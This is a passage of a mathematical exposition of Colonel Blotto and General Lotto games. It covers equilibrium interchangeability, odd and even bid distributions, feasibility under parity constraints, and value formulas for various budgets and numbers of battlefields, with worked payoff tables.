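Suppose A learned the plain shuffle from one textbook and B learned the 0-1-2 cycle from another, which pairs it with the half-and-half mixture. If they play these strategies against each other, the expected payoff is still 2/9. It stays 2/9 however each player chooses among their optimal strategies, even if they switch between rounds or misjudge which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

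In a coordination game, by contrast, players need to make matching choices. Suppose two friends want to meet but cannot talk beforehand, and each goes either to the station or to the café. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the station, and another for both to go to the café. These equilibria give the same payoffs but are not interchangeable, because the friends miss each other if one follows the first and the other follows the second. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of only 1/2.

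Changing the tie rule can bring this problem into Blotto. Suppose each player has 120 units for six battlefields, and one uses only odd numbers while the other uses only even numbers. They are in equilibrium whether a tie counts half for each player or, as in Arad and Rubinstein's tournament, nothing. Each expects to win three battlefields, and swapping their roles gives another equilibrium.

If both players take the odd numbers from 1 to 39, they tie on each battlefield with probability 1/20. When ties count half, each still expects 3, and this pairing is also an equilibrium. When ties count nothing, each expects only 6 × 19/40 = 2.85, and either could raise this to 3 by switching to even numbers. In that case the players need to know who takes odd numbers and who takes even. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski remark that such an asymmetric equilibrium is hard to coordinate on.

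The equilibria at the friends' two meeting places have equal payoffs but are not interchangeable. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* gives an example of interchangeable equilibria with different payoffs. Two players compete on two battlefields, each may send up to 2 units in total, and each unit sent costs its owner 1. A player's payoff is battlefields won minus battlefields lost, minus this cost. For both players, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are equilibrium strategies, and every pairing of them is an equilibrium. The payoffs range from 0 each, when both players choose (0,0), to −2 each, when both choose (1,1).

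A first unit on a battlefield turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. This gain exactly equals the unit's cost, so the sender is indifferent to sending it, but the opponent loses a point. Within this set of strategies, each player's payoff is minus the number of units the other sends, so a player's choice affects only the rival's payoff.

These equilibria are interchangeable because the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. If we add the opponent's costs to each player's payoff, the two payoffs sum to zero. This doesn't change how either player ranks their own strategies, since a player cannot influence what the opponent spends. The adjusted game therefore has the same equilibria, and the chain of inequalities applies to it. The adjusted payoffs must be the same in every equilibrium, but the original payoffs need not be.

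Both properties fail when the players value the battlefields differently. Kovenock and Roberson work out an example in the General Lotto game, where a player has to meet the budget only on average, with a divisible resource. The players have equal budgets, and each player's battlefield values add up to 1. They agree about a tenth of the battlefields. On half of the rest, A's value is nine times B's, and on the other half it is the other way round. The game has five sets of equilibrium marginal distributions. Each has its own ratio between the implicit prices that the budgets put on A's and B's resources:

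| A's price divided by B's | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.926 | 0.538 |
| 0.57 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 1.76 | 0.762 | 0.865 |
| 6.24 | 0.538 | 0.926 |

A prefers the equilibrium in the top row and B the one in the bottom row, while the middle row has the highest total payoff. The equilibria are also not interchangeable. In equilibrium, both players must have the same largest bid on each battlefield, and on some battlefields that bid differs between rows. If the players follow different rows, their strategies therefore do not form an equilibrium.

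The example carries over to the Colonel Blotto game if there are enough battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson prove that an equilibrium of the Lotto game has a Blotto counterpart with the same marginals and payoffs whenever each group of battlefields with the same pair of values is large enough. The required size depends on how lopsided the bidding is in that group. In this example, 260 battlefields are enough for all five rows.

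### How many allocations an equilibrium can use

In B(4,3;3), A's optimal strategies use 6 of its 15 allocations, and B's use 6 of its 10. In other games, the sets of allocations used can be far larger. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski study games in which both players have N units and the number of battlefields K is even and divides N. They prove that every allocation with at most 2N/K units on each battlefield, twice the even share, has positive probability in some equilibrium.

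The proof starts with an optimal strategy and swaps numbers between two of its allocations. Suppose a player has 8 units for four battlefields, so the limit is 4 per battlefield. The strategy sends 4 units to the first two battlefields and 4 to the last two. Within each pair, one battlefield gets a number of units drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 4, and the other gets the rest. There are 25 equally likely allocations, and each battlefield gets every number from 0 to 4 with probability 1/5, so the strategy is optimal.

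The allocation (4,3,1,0) is not among the 25, because its first two numbers add up to 7, but (4,0,1,3) and (1,3,4,0) are. If we replace these two with (4,3,1,0) and (1,0,4,3), the first battlefield still gets 4 in one case and 1 in the other, the second still gets 0 in one and 3 in the other, and the third and fourth also get the same numbers as before. The payoff depends only on the marginal distributions, which are unchanged, so the new mixture is also optimal. The same swap works for any allocation within the limit.

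Under the standard tie rule, no equilibrium strategy sends more than 2N/K units to a battlefield with positive probability. Suppose one did. By interchangeability, it would be a best response to the equilibrium strategy whose number of units on each battlefield is uniformly distributed from 0 to 2N/K. Against that strategy, each unit up to the limit adds the same amount to the expected payoff. The first unit beyond the limit adds only half as much, because it only turns a possible tie into a win, and further units add nothing. An allocation that exceeds the limit therefore earns less than the value, so no best response can include it.

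For 120 units on six battlefields, the limit is 40 units on each, and 63,738,149 allocations stay within it. So about 27% of all allocations are part of some optimal strategy.

### Predicting the opponent and exploiting mistakes

Equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can use any equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. The strategy guarantees an expected payoff at least as high as the player's equilibrium payoff, regardless of how rational or well informed the opponent is. Paarporn and Marden call it a security strategy and compare it to a controller that engineers design to limit the effect of the worst possible disturbance.

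Payoff equivalence and interchangeability are much less useful to an observer who wants to predict what the players will do. In the game with 120 units, equilibrium theory excludes an allocation such as (60,60,0,0,0,0), but it leaves tens of millions of others and does not rank them. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski consider two ways to narrow the choice. The first is to vary the value of a tie slightly. If a tie is worth a little less than half a battlefield, pairs in which both players use only odd numbers, or both use only even numbers, stop being equilibria. If a tie is worth a little more than half, pairs in which one player uses only odd numbers and the other only even numbers stop being equilibria. The only strategies that survive both changes spread the probability on each battlefield evenly over all numbers from 0 to 2N/K. Many different mixtures of allocations produce these marginal distributions.

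Their other approach is to simulate learning. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski ran this for 50 million rounds on the Arad–Rubinstein game, ignoring the order of the battlefields, and obtained a mixture of 11,008 unordered allocations. The even split ⟨20,20,20,20,20,20⟩ was both the most likely allocation in the mixture and the most common choice in the experiment. Eight of the experiment's nine most common choices were among the 30 most likely in the mixture. The exception was (120,0,0,0,0,0), which came fourth in the experiment although no equilibrium uses it. The allocation that won the tournament, (31,31,31,23,2,2), ranked 272nd in the mixture. The fit is suggestive, but it rests on one learning rule, and equilibrium theory provides no reason to prefer that rule to another.

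An optimal strategy may also miss chances to profit from a weak opponent. Suppose B plays (2,1,0) in every round of B(4,3;3). Both the plain shuffle and the half-and-half mixture earn A 2/9 per round, the same as against perfect play. If A notices and plays (2,1,1) every time, it gets 1/3. But B could then notice and switch to (0,2,1), which holds A to 0.

A can sometimes profit from B's mistakes without taking any risk, because optimal strategies that do equally well against perfect play may earn different payoffs against mistakes. If B sends all 3 units to one battlefield, the plain shuffle earns 3/9 and the half-and-half mixture only 2/9. The two earn the same against every other allocation, so A has no reason to choose the mixture. B's choice between its two cycles does not affect the payoff, because they have the same marginal distributions.

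## The Lotto games used to solve Blotto

Ignoring the order of the battlefields leaves A with four allocations and B with three in B(4,3;3), so a payoff table with twelve cells is enough to solve it. For 120 units on six battlefields, the same kind of table has about 190 billion cells. Hart avoids the table by replacing Blotto with two games, each easier than the last. In the Colonel Lotto game, the players no longer decide which battlefield gets which number. In the General Lotto game, they also need to meet their budgets only on average. Many General Lotto games can be solved with a little algebra, and the hard part is then turning the solution back into allocations that a player can make.

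### Matching the parts at random

The Colonel Lotto game, which already served to solve B(4,3;3), matches the parts of two unordered allocations at random. Each of A's K numbers is equally likely to meet any of B's, so A's expected payoff is the average over all K² pairs:

(1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j sign(x_i − y_j).

To see why the game has the same value as Blotto, suppose A shuffles the numbers x before playing them in Blotto, and B sends y_j units to battlefield j. Each of A's numbers lands on battlefield j with probability 1/K, so A's expected score there is (1/K) Σ_i sign(x_i − y_j). Averaging over the battlefields gives the formula above. The order of B's numbers doesn't affect this average, so only one player needs to shuffle.

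Let V be the value of the Colonel Lotto game. If A takes an optimal mixed strategy for that game and shuffles every draw, A earns at least V in Blotto against any allocation of B's. If B does the same, A earns at most V. The Blotto game therefore also has value V. Hart also showed that shuffling turns the optimal strategies of the Colonel Lotto game into exactly those optimal Blotto strategies that treat all battlefields alike.

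### Meeting the budget on average

An unordered allocation is also a probability distribution. If we pick one of the three numbers in ⟨2,1,1⟩ at random, we get 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. The average is 4/3, which is the budget of 4 divided by the three battlefields. Let X be a number picked at random from A's allocation and Y one picked from B's. All K² pairs are equally likely, so A's payoff in the Colonel Lotto game is

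P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

The General Lotto game keeps this payoff, but each player draws a bid from a distribution of their choice on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The distribution's average must be a = A/K for player A and b = B/K for player B. There is no limit on a single bid and no fixed total that bids must add up to, so a player with an average bid of 1 could bid 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The players don't need to randomise over distributions, since a mixture of two distributions with the same average is another distribution with that average.

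Each player has infinitely many distributions to choose from, so the minimax theorem for finite games does not apply directly. Hart instead found a strategy that guarantees one player at least a certain expected payoff and a strategy for the other player that holds the first to at most that same payoff, which proves that the game has a value.

### The odd and even distributions

Two families of distributions do most of the work. For a whole number m,

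- O(m) gives probability 1/m to each of the odd numbers 1, 3, ..., 2m − 1
- E(m) gives probability 1/(m + 1) to each of the even numbers 0, 2, ..., 2m.

Both have average m.

A bid of 0 against O(m) always loses, so it scores −1. Now raise the bid one unit at a time. Going from 0 to 1 turns a loss against the number 1 into a tie, and going from 1 to 2 turns that tie into a win. The next two units do the same for the number 3, and so on. Each unit improves the result against a single number, which has probability 1/m, so each adds 1/m to the score. A bid of i therefore scores

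i/m − 1, for i from 0 to 2m.

At 2m the score reaches 1, and further units add nothing.

Against E(m), a bid of 0 ties with 0 and loses to the other m numbers, for a score of −m/(m + 1). Each further unit again turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, this time against a number with probability 1/(m + 1). A bid of i scores

(i − m)/(m + 1), for i from 0 to 2m + 1.

For m = 2, the scores are:

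| Bid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against O(2), which draws 1 or 3 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Against E(2), which draws 0, 2 or 4 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The scores lie on a straight line until they reach 1. An opponent whose bids average c therefore scores exactly c/m − 1 against O(m), however they spread their bids, as long as no bid goes past the end of the line. Bids past that point waste units and lower the score. Likewise, an opponent with average c scores at most (c − m)/(m + 1) against E(m).

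When both players have an average budget of m, O(m) and E(m) each keep the opponent's expected payoff at or below 0, so both are optimal. Any mixture of them is also optimal, and Hart proved that no other strategy is.

Suppose instead that A's average budget is m and B's is some smaller b. A can play O(m), which limits B's payoff to at most b/m − 1 and so guarantees A at least 1 − b/m. B can limit A to the same amount by bidding 0 with probability 1 − b/m and otherwise drawing from O(m) or E(m), which makes B's average bid (b/m) × m = b. A's payoff is at most 1 when B bids 0, and at most 0 on average against O(m) or E(m), because A's own average is m. A's overall expected payoff is therefore at most 1 − b/m, so the value of the game is 1 − b/m.

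A player whose average budget a lies strictly between the whole numbers m and m + 1 can mix E(m) and O(m + 1) so that the average is a. The scores against E(m) and O(m + 1) both rise by 1/(m + 1) per unit bid, so a bid of i scores at most (i − a)/(m + 1) against the mixture. If both players have budget a, each can hold the other to 0 in this way.

Dziubiński and Jahn, in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, study a related game without budgets. Two bidders compete for one prize, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. The higher bid wins, and a tie gives each bidder the prize with probability 1/2. Against O(m), a bid of i up to 2m wins with probability i/(2m). If the prize is worth 2m, each extra unit up to that limit raises the expected winnings by 1 and costs 1, so the bidder is indifferent between all bids from 0 to 2m.

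Dziubiński and Jahn prove that every equilibrium of the auction is also an equilibrium of the General Lotto game in which the budgets equal the bidders' average bids. A bidder who switches to another distribution with the same average bid pays the same on average. In equilibrium, the switch does not help in the auction, so it cannot raise the chance of winning and does not help in the General Lotto game either.

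### Turning a distribution back into allocations

A General Lotto distribution is feasible for a player if some mixture of real allocations produces it.

If both players have feasible optimal strategies in the General Lotto game, the mixtures that produce them are optimal in the Colonel Lotto game and, after shuffling, in Blotto. An optimal General Lotto strategy guarantees its payoff against every distribution with the opponent's average, and each of the opponent's real allocations corresponds to such a distribution. Each player can therefore guarantee the same payoff in all three games, so the games have the same value.

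By Hart's parity conditions, given earlier, O(m) is feasible for a player with mK units exactly when mK and K are both even or both odd, and E(m) is feasible exactly when mK is even. The construction of both handles the battlefields in small groups.

When K is even, the player pairs up the battlefields and gives each pair 2m units. To produce O(m), the player splits the units in each pair as (1, 2m − 1), (3, 2m − 3) and so on up to (2m − 1, 1), all with equal probability. With 4 units on two battlefields, the player chooses (1, 3) or (3, 1) with probability 1/2 each. To produce E(m), the player uses the even splits from (0, 2m) to (2m, 0).

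When K is odd, pairing leaves a battlefield over, so the player handles three battlefields together and pairs the rest. The group of three needs its own list of allocations. For 12 units, Dziubiński's version of the construction chooses with equal probability among

(0,4,8), (2,6,4), (4,8,0), (0,6,6) and (2,8,2).

The numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 each appear three times in this list, so after shuffling, every battlefield gets each number with probability 1/5, which is the distribution E(4). Adding one unit to every number gives O(5) for a player with 15 units.

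The same approach solves the game of 7 units each on three battlefields that Borel considered in 1921. The average budget per battlefield is 7/3, so a player wants to draw each bid from E(2) with probability 2/3 and from O(3) with probability 1/3. This gives 0, 2 and 4 probability 2/9 each, and 1, 3 and 5 probability 1/9 each. A player can do this by choosing ⟨4,2,1⟩, ⟨4,3,0⟩ or ⟨5,2,0⟩ with equal probability and shuffling the three numbers across the battlefields, because 0, 2 and 4 each appear twice in these allocations and 1, 3 and 5 each appear once. A bid of i scores at most (i − 7/3)/3 against this strategy, so an opponent's three bids, which add up to 7, score at most 0 in total. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski credit Hart with solving this game, 87 years after Borel's note.

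### Solving B(4,3;2)

In B(4,3;2), the average budgets are a = 2 and b = 3/2, so the General Lotto value is 1 − (3/2)/2 = 1/4. A's optimal strategy is O(2), which A can produce by playing (1,3) or (3,1) with equal probability. Against this strategy, a bid of i earns B i/2 − 1. B's two bids add up to 3, so B's payoff is (3/2 − 2)/2 = −1/4 whichever allocation B chooses, and A guarantees 1/4.

The recipe above, in which B bids 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise draws from O(2) or E(2), is infeasible with either distribution. E(2) sometimes gives a bid of 4, which is more units than B has. With O(2), B would bid 0 with probability 1/4, and 1 and 3 with probability 3/8 each. But when B sends 3 units to one battlefield, the other gets none, so 0 has to be as common as 3.

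Another optimal strategy in the General Lotto game bids 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. A's scores against it are:

| A's bid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

A bid of i scores i/2 − 3/4 for i up to 3, and less than that for larger bids. A's bids average 2, so A scores at most 1/4. B can produce this distribution by playing (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) or (3,0) with equal probability. Both players' strategies in the General Lotto equilibrium are therefore feasible, and the value of B(4,3;2) is 1/4.

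Dziubiński generalises B's strategy to every game in which A has mK units and B has 2m − 1. B picks two battlefields at random and splits all its units between them, with every split equally likely.

### What the General Lotto game can miss

A strategy can be optimal in Blotto without being optimal in the General Lotto game. In B(4,2;2), A's optimal allocation (2,2), which guarantees the value of 1/2, corresponds to always bidding 2 in the General Lotto game. An opponent with an average budget of 1 can reply by bidding 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and A then earns only 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. B can't make this reply in Blotto because it has only 2 units. A's only optimal General Lotto strategy is O(2), and the corresponding mixture of (1,3) and (3,1) also earns 1/2 in B(4,2;2).

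The General Lotto game can also miss some of B's optimal Blotto strategies. In B(4,3;2), B can hold A to 1/4 by tossing a coin between (3,0) and (0,3). Against a bid of 0 or 3 with equal probability, A scores 0 by bidding 1 and 1 by bidding 4. A General Lotto player with an average budget of 2 could bid 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, and earn 1/3, so the coin toss is not optimal for B in that game. In Blotto, A can bid 4 on one battlefield only by bidding 0 on the other. Playing (4,0) earns 1/2 against (3,0) and 0 against (0,3), or 1/4 on average.

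When only one player has an optimal General Lotto strategy that is feasible in Blotto, the General Lotto value is guaranteed only to bound the Blotto value, from below if that player is A and from above if it is B. The bound is sometimes exact. In B(6,4;3), A's only optimal General Lotto strategy is O(2), which plays 1 and 3 with equal probability, and a player with 6 units cannot carry it out on three battlefields. But A can play (2,2,2) and earn at least 1/3 against every allocation of 4 units. This equals the General Lotto value, and B has a feasible strategy that holds A to it.

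With one more unit for B, the infeasibility costs A something. In B(6,5;3), the General Lotto value is 1/6, but A can't guarantee that much in Blotto. The best A can do is to shuffle ⟨3,2,1⟩ with probability 2/3 and ⟨3,3,0⟩ with probability 1/3. In ninths, A's payoffs are:

| A's strategy | B: ⟨5,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨4,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨3,2,0⟩ | B: ⟨3,1,1⟩ | B: ⟨2,2,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨3,2,1⟩ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
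| ⟨3,3,0⟩ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The mixture | 7/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | 7/3 |

The mixture guarantees A 4/27. B can hold A to that by playing a random ordering of ⟨4,1,0⟩ with probability 1/3 and of ⟨3,2,0⟩ with probability 2/3. Against this strategy, ⟨3,2,1⟩, ⟨3,3,0⟩ and ⟨4,1,1⟩ each earn A 4/27, and A's other four unordered allocations earn less.

According to Paarporn and Marden, when the resource is divisible and the budgets are unequal, the stronger player earns less in the General Lotto game than in Blotto, because the looser budget constraint gives the weaker player more flexibility. The gap closes as the number of battlefields grows, and they consider the General Lotto game an accurate approximation from about ten battlefields. With whole units, the stronger player can earn either more or less in the General Lotto game than in Blotto. In B(6,5;3), the stronger player earns 1/6 in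 the General Lotto game and 4/27 in Blotto, while in B(4,3;3) the payoffs are 1/6 and 2/9.

### More distributions to choose from

Hart found every optimal strategy of the General Lotto game for equal budgets, but only some for unequal budgets. Dziubiński found the rest in 2012. Having more strategies helps in solving Blotto because a player needs only one that is feasible there.

Several of the new distributions are made by slightly changing the old ones. The player draws a number from O(m) and, if it is at most a chosen limit, tosses a coin to move it up or down by one unit. With O(2) and a limit of 1, this gives 0 and 2 with probability 1/4 each and 3 with probability 1/2, so the average is still 2.

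Nudging hardly changes how well an opponent's bids do. An opposing bid of 1 used to tie with the 1. Now it beats the 0 and loses to the 2 equally often, so its average payoff is unchanged. A bid of 2 does slightly worse than before, because some of its wins become ties. Only a bid of 0 does better, because it sometimes ties where it always lost. A weaker player who often bids 0 can tolerate this, because against those bids an opposing 0 only ties, while any other bid wins.

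Another addition is the uniform distribution on the even numbers from 2 to 2m − 2, which for m = 2 means always bidding 2. B uses the m = 2 case when tossing a coin between (2,0) and (0,2) in B(4,2;2). B also uses it in the strategy that solved B(4,3;2), which bids 0 with probability 1/4, draws from O(2) with probability 1/2 and bids 2 with probability 1/4.

When A is not a multiple of K, the new distributions help the stronger player too. In B(4,3;3), A's average budget is 4/3. Hart's strategy for A draws from O(1) with probability 2/3 and from O(2) with probability 1/3, so A bids 1 with probability 5/6 and 3 with probability 1/6. A cannot play this strategy in the Blotto game, because three odd bids cannot add up to 4.

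Nudging E(1) gives an alternative. E(1) draws 0 or 2, and the coin moves the 0 to 1 or −1. The player cannot bid −1, so they discard it and draw again, which gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. Mixing this equally with O(1), which always draws 1, gives 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. This mixture is feasible because A gets it by shuffling ⟨2,1,1⟩, the plain shuffle that solved the game earlier.

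In 2017, Dziubiński turned to equal budgets and determined which mixtures of O(m) and E(m) a player with mK units can carry out:

| Battlefields | Budget | Feasible mixtures of O(m) and E(m) |
|---|---|---|
| K even | any multiple of K | all |
| K odd | odd | those with weight at least 1/K on O(m) |
| K odd | even | those with weight at least 1/K on E(m) |

The limits follow from parity. An odd budget requires an odd number of units on at least one battlefield. If the budget is even and K is odd, at least one battlefield must receive an even number, because K odd numbers add up to an odd total. Dziubiński showed that every mixture within these limits is feasible by building strategies for any number of battlefields out of strategies for two and three.

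### When the weaker player has an odd budget

Let m be A/K rounded down, and let b be B's average number of units per battlefield. If A is not a multiple of K and b is at most m, B has only one optimal strategy in the General Lotto game. B bids 0 with probability 1 − b/m and otherwise draws from E(m), so all of B's bids are even. This strategy is feasible in Blotto exactly when B's budget is even and at least 2m. For example, in B(4,2;3), B would bid 0 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, by sending both units to a random battlefield.

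When B's budget is odd, every allocation B can choose puts an odd number of units on at least one battlefield, so after shuffling, each battlefield receives an odd number with probability at least 1/K. The General Lotto game doesn't include this constraint, so it gives B a payoff that B can't achieve in Blotto. Dziubiński's 2025 paper adds the constraint in the constrained General Lotto game, where B must bid an odd number with probability at least c and A faces no new constraint. Setting c = 1/K makes this game match a Blotto game in which B's budget is odd.

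In B(4,3;3), the constraint lowers B's payoff by 1/18. Without it, B would bid 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the value would be 1/6. With c = 1/3, B's optimal strategy is to bid 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each, which B can do by shuffling ⟨2,1,0⟩. Against A's plain shuffle, B scores −1 with a bid of 0, −1/3 with a bid of 1, and 2/3 with a bid of 2. Mixing 0 and 2 equally uses one unit on average and scores −1/6, so bidding 1 instead is worse by 1/6. B has to bid 1 a third of the time, so B loses a further 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, and A's payoff rises from 1/6 to 2/9, the value found earlier from the full table.

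A gets this gain only with the right General Lotto strategy. Against Hart's mixture of 1 and 3, B's scores for 0, 1 and 2 lie on a straight line, so B loses nothing by bidding 1 and A earns only 1/6.

Let α be the fractional part of A/K. Dziubiński states that, in general, the constraint raises A's payoff by c/(m(m + 1)) times the larger of α and 1 − α. This must be a mistake, because the strategies the paper lists for B limit the increase to c/(m(m + 1)) times the smaller. In B(4,3;3), where α = 1/3, the printed formula gives A a payoff of 5/18, but B can hold A to 4/18 by shuffling ⟨2,1,0⟩.

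The constraint is unnecessary when A is a multiple of K. B then has optimal General Lotto strategies that use odd numbers, and for every odd budget from 2m − 1 up to A, one of them is feasible, as in B(4,3;2).

Dziubiński carries out the solutions of the constrained game by combining strategies for groups of two to five battlefields. This works for A in every case except on three battlefields with 7, 13 or 19 units. With 7 units, A would need to send 1, 2, 3 and 4 units to a battlefield with probabilities 7/18, 2/18, 5/18 and 4/18. Since A never leaves a battlefield empty, sending 4 units to one battlefield means sending 2 and 1 to the others. A would therefore have to send 2 units at least as often as 4, but the distribution makes 2 only half as likely as 4.

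## The value for different budgets and numbers of battlefields

No known formula gives the value of B(A,B;K) for all whole numbers A, B and K. The known formulas depend on how B's budget compares with m and Km, where m is A/K rounded down. A can put m units on every battlefield, which uses Km units and leaves a remainder of R. In B(8,4;3), m and R are both 2.

| Budgets | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
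| B = A | 0 | B(7,7;3) = 0 |
| Km < B < A | (A − B)/(K(m + 1)) | B(5,4;3) = 1/6 |
| R = 0, A and K both even or both odd, B ≥ 2m − 2 | 1 − B/A | B(9,4;3) = 5/9 |
| R > 0, B even, 2m ≤ B ≤ Km | V₀ = 1 − B(K − R)/(K²m) − BR/(K²(m + 1)) | B(4,2;3) = 4/9 |
| R > 0, B odd, 2m < B ≤ Km | V₀ + min(R, K − R)/(K²m(m + 1)) | B(5,3;3) = 7/18 |
| B = m, with m ≤ 2 or K − R ≤ 2 | 1 − (K − R)/K² | B(3,1;2) = 3/4 |
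| B < m | 1 | B(5,1;2) = 1 |

The row for odd B has a few possible exceptions when there are three battlefields. Several rows differ from the formulas Dziubiński printed in 2025 because those formulas fail for some small games.

### Equal and nearly equal budgets

With equal budgets the game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee more than the other and the value is 0.

If B has fewer units than A but more than Km, both players average between m and m + 1 units per battlefield. Dziubiński credits Hart with solving this case. Each player mixes E(m) and O(m + 1) in the proportion that matches their budget, so each unit the opponent sends to a battlefield adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the opponent's score there. A has A − B more units than B, and the payoff is an average over K battlefields, so the value is (A − B)/(K(m + 1)).

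In B(5,4;3), A can shuffle ⟨3,1,1⟩ or ⟨3,2,0⟩, and B can shuffle ⟨2,2,0⟩ or ⟨3,1,0⟩, in both cases with probability 1/2 each. The scores against these strategies are:

| Units sent to a battlefield | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's score against A's mixture | −5/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A's score against B's mixture | −2/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

Each of the first three units on a battlefield adds 1/2, and a fourth adds less. With no units placed, B's total over the three battlefields is 3 × (−5/6) = −5/2. B's 4 units add at most 2, so B's total is at most −1/2 and B's payoff, which is a third of the total, is at most −1/6. A's total starts at −2 and A's 5 units add at most 5/2, so A's total is at most 1/2 and A's payoff at most 1/6. The value is therefore 1/6.

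If A has fewer units than there are battlefields, m is 0 and this formula covers every possible B. The value is then (A − B)/K, and both players can send single units to randomly chosen battlefields.

### When A can divide its units evenly

If K divides A, the formula is 1 − B/A, so A's payoff depends only on the ratio of the budgets. As in the General Lotto game, A guarantees this payoff by drawing from O(m), which is feasible only if A and K are both even or both odd.

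B can hold A to the same amount if B has at least 2m − 2 units. In B(9,4;3), where m is 3, A plays ⟨1,3,5⟩ in random order. B shuffles ⟨4,0,0⟩ with probability 2/3 and ⟨2,2,0⟩ with probability 1/3. Each battlefield then gets no units with probability 5/9, and 2 or 4 units with probability 2/9 each. A's scores are:

| Units A sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 | 1 |

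If A sends x units to a battlefield, its score there is (2x − 1)/9 when x is from 1 to 5, and less than this formula gives when x is 0 or more than 5. With 9 units on three battlefields, A's total score is therefore at most (18 − 3)/9 = 5/3, and its payoff is at most 5/9.

The parity condition excludes games in which K is odd and A/K is even. In the table that opens his paper, Dziubiński lists these among the solved games, but his proof requires A and K to have the same parity. With 6 units on three battlefields, for example, A cannot carry out O(2). The actual values, including the two found earlier, are:

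| B's units | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − B/A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Value of B(6,B;3) | 2/3 | 13/27 | 1/3 | 4/27 |

The formula is right when B is even and 1/54 too high when B is odd. For B = 3, A's best mixture shuffles ⟨3,2,1⟩ with probability 2/3 and ⟨4,1,1⟩ with probability 1/3. Against ⟨3,0,0⟩, ⟨2,1,0⟩ and ⟨1,1,1⟩, ⟨3,2,1⟩ earns 4/9, 5/9 and 6/9, and ⟨4,1,1⟩ earns 5/9, 3/9 and 3/9. The mixture therefore earns 13/27 against each of the first two and 5/9 against the third. B can limit A to 13/27 by shuffling ⟨3,0,0⟩ with probability 2/3 and ⟨2,1,0⟩ with probability 1/3, so the value is 13/27.

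For larger games of this kind, 1 − B/A is still an upper bound on the value when B ≥ 2m − 2, because B's strategies do not depend on the parity of K. Only the part of the argument that uses A's strategies fails.

### When A has units left over

Suppose K does not divide A, and B is even and lies between 2m and Km. A can then draw from O(m) with probability 1 − R/K and from O(m + 1) with probability R/K, and its guarantee is the corresponding average of two simpler ones:

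V₀ = (1 − R/K) × [1 − B/(Km)] + (R/K) × [1 − B/(K(m + 1))].

The two terms in square brackets are what 1 − B/A would give if A had Km or K(m + 1) units. So if B and K stay fixed while A grows, V₀ rises in a straight line from one multiple of K to the next. The curve 1 − B/A bends downwards, so the straight line runs below it except at its ends. Dziubiński writes the same value as

(A − B)/A − (B/A) × R(K − R)/(K²m(m + 1)),

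which separates out the loss from the units A cannot spread evenly. The loss disappears when R is 0.

When A and K have different parity, A cannot use this mixture of odd numbers, but Dziubiński shows that A always has another strategy that guarantees the same expected payoff. B limits A's expected payoff to V₀ with the all-even strategy described earlier.

In B(4,2;3), m and R are both 1, so the formula gives a value of 1 − 4/9 − 1/9 = 4/9. If B sends both units to a random battlefield, A's four unordered allocations ⟨4,0,0⟩, ⟨3,1,0⟩, ⟨2,2,0⟩ and ⟨2,1,1⟩ earn 1/9, 3/9, 3/9 and 4/9, so A can get at most 4/9. If A assigns ⟨2,1,1⟩ to the battlefields in random order, it earns 4/9 against ⟨2,0,0⟩ and 5/9 against ⟨1,1,0⟩, so A can guarantee at least 4/9.

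### The price of an odd budget

If B's budget is odd, B cannot use the all-even strategy, and the value is higher than V₀ by min(R, K − R)/(K²m(m + 1)).

B(5,3;3) is a convenient test because R is 2 and K − R is 1, so the larger and the smaller of the two give different answers. In ninths, the payoffs to A are:

| A's unordered allocation | B: ⟨3,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨2,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨1,1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
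| ⟨5,0,0⟩ | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| ⟨4,1,0⟩ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ⟨3,2,0⟩ | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ⟨3,1,1⟩ | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| ⟨2,2,1⟩ | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If A plays the last two rows with equal probability, it earns at least 7/18 against every column. If B plays the first two columns with equal probability, A earns at most 7/18 from any row. The value is therefore 7/18, which is 1/18 more than V₀ = 6/18.

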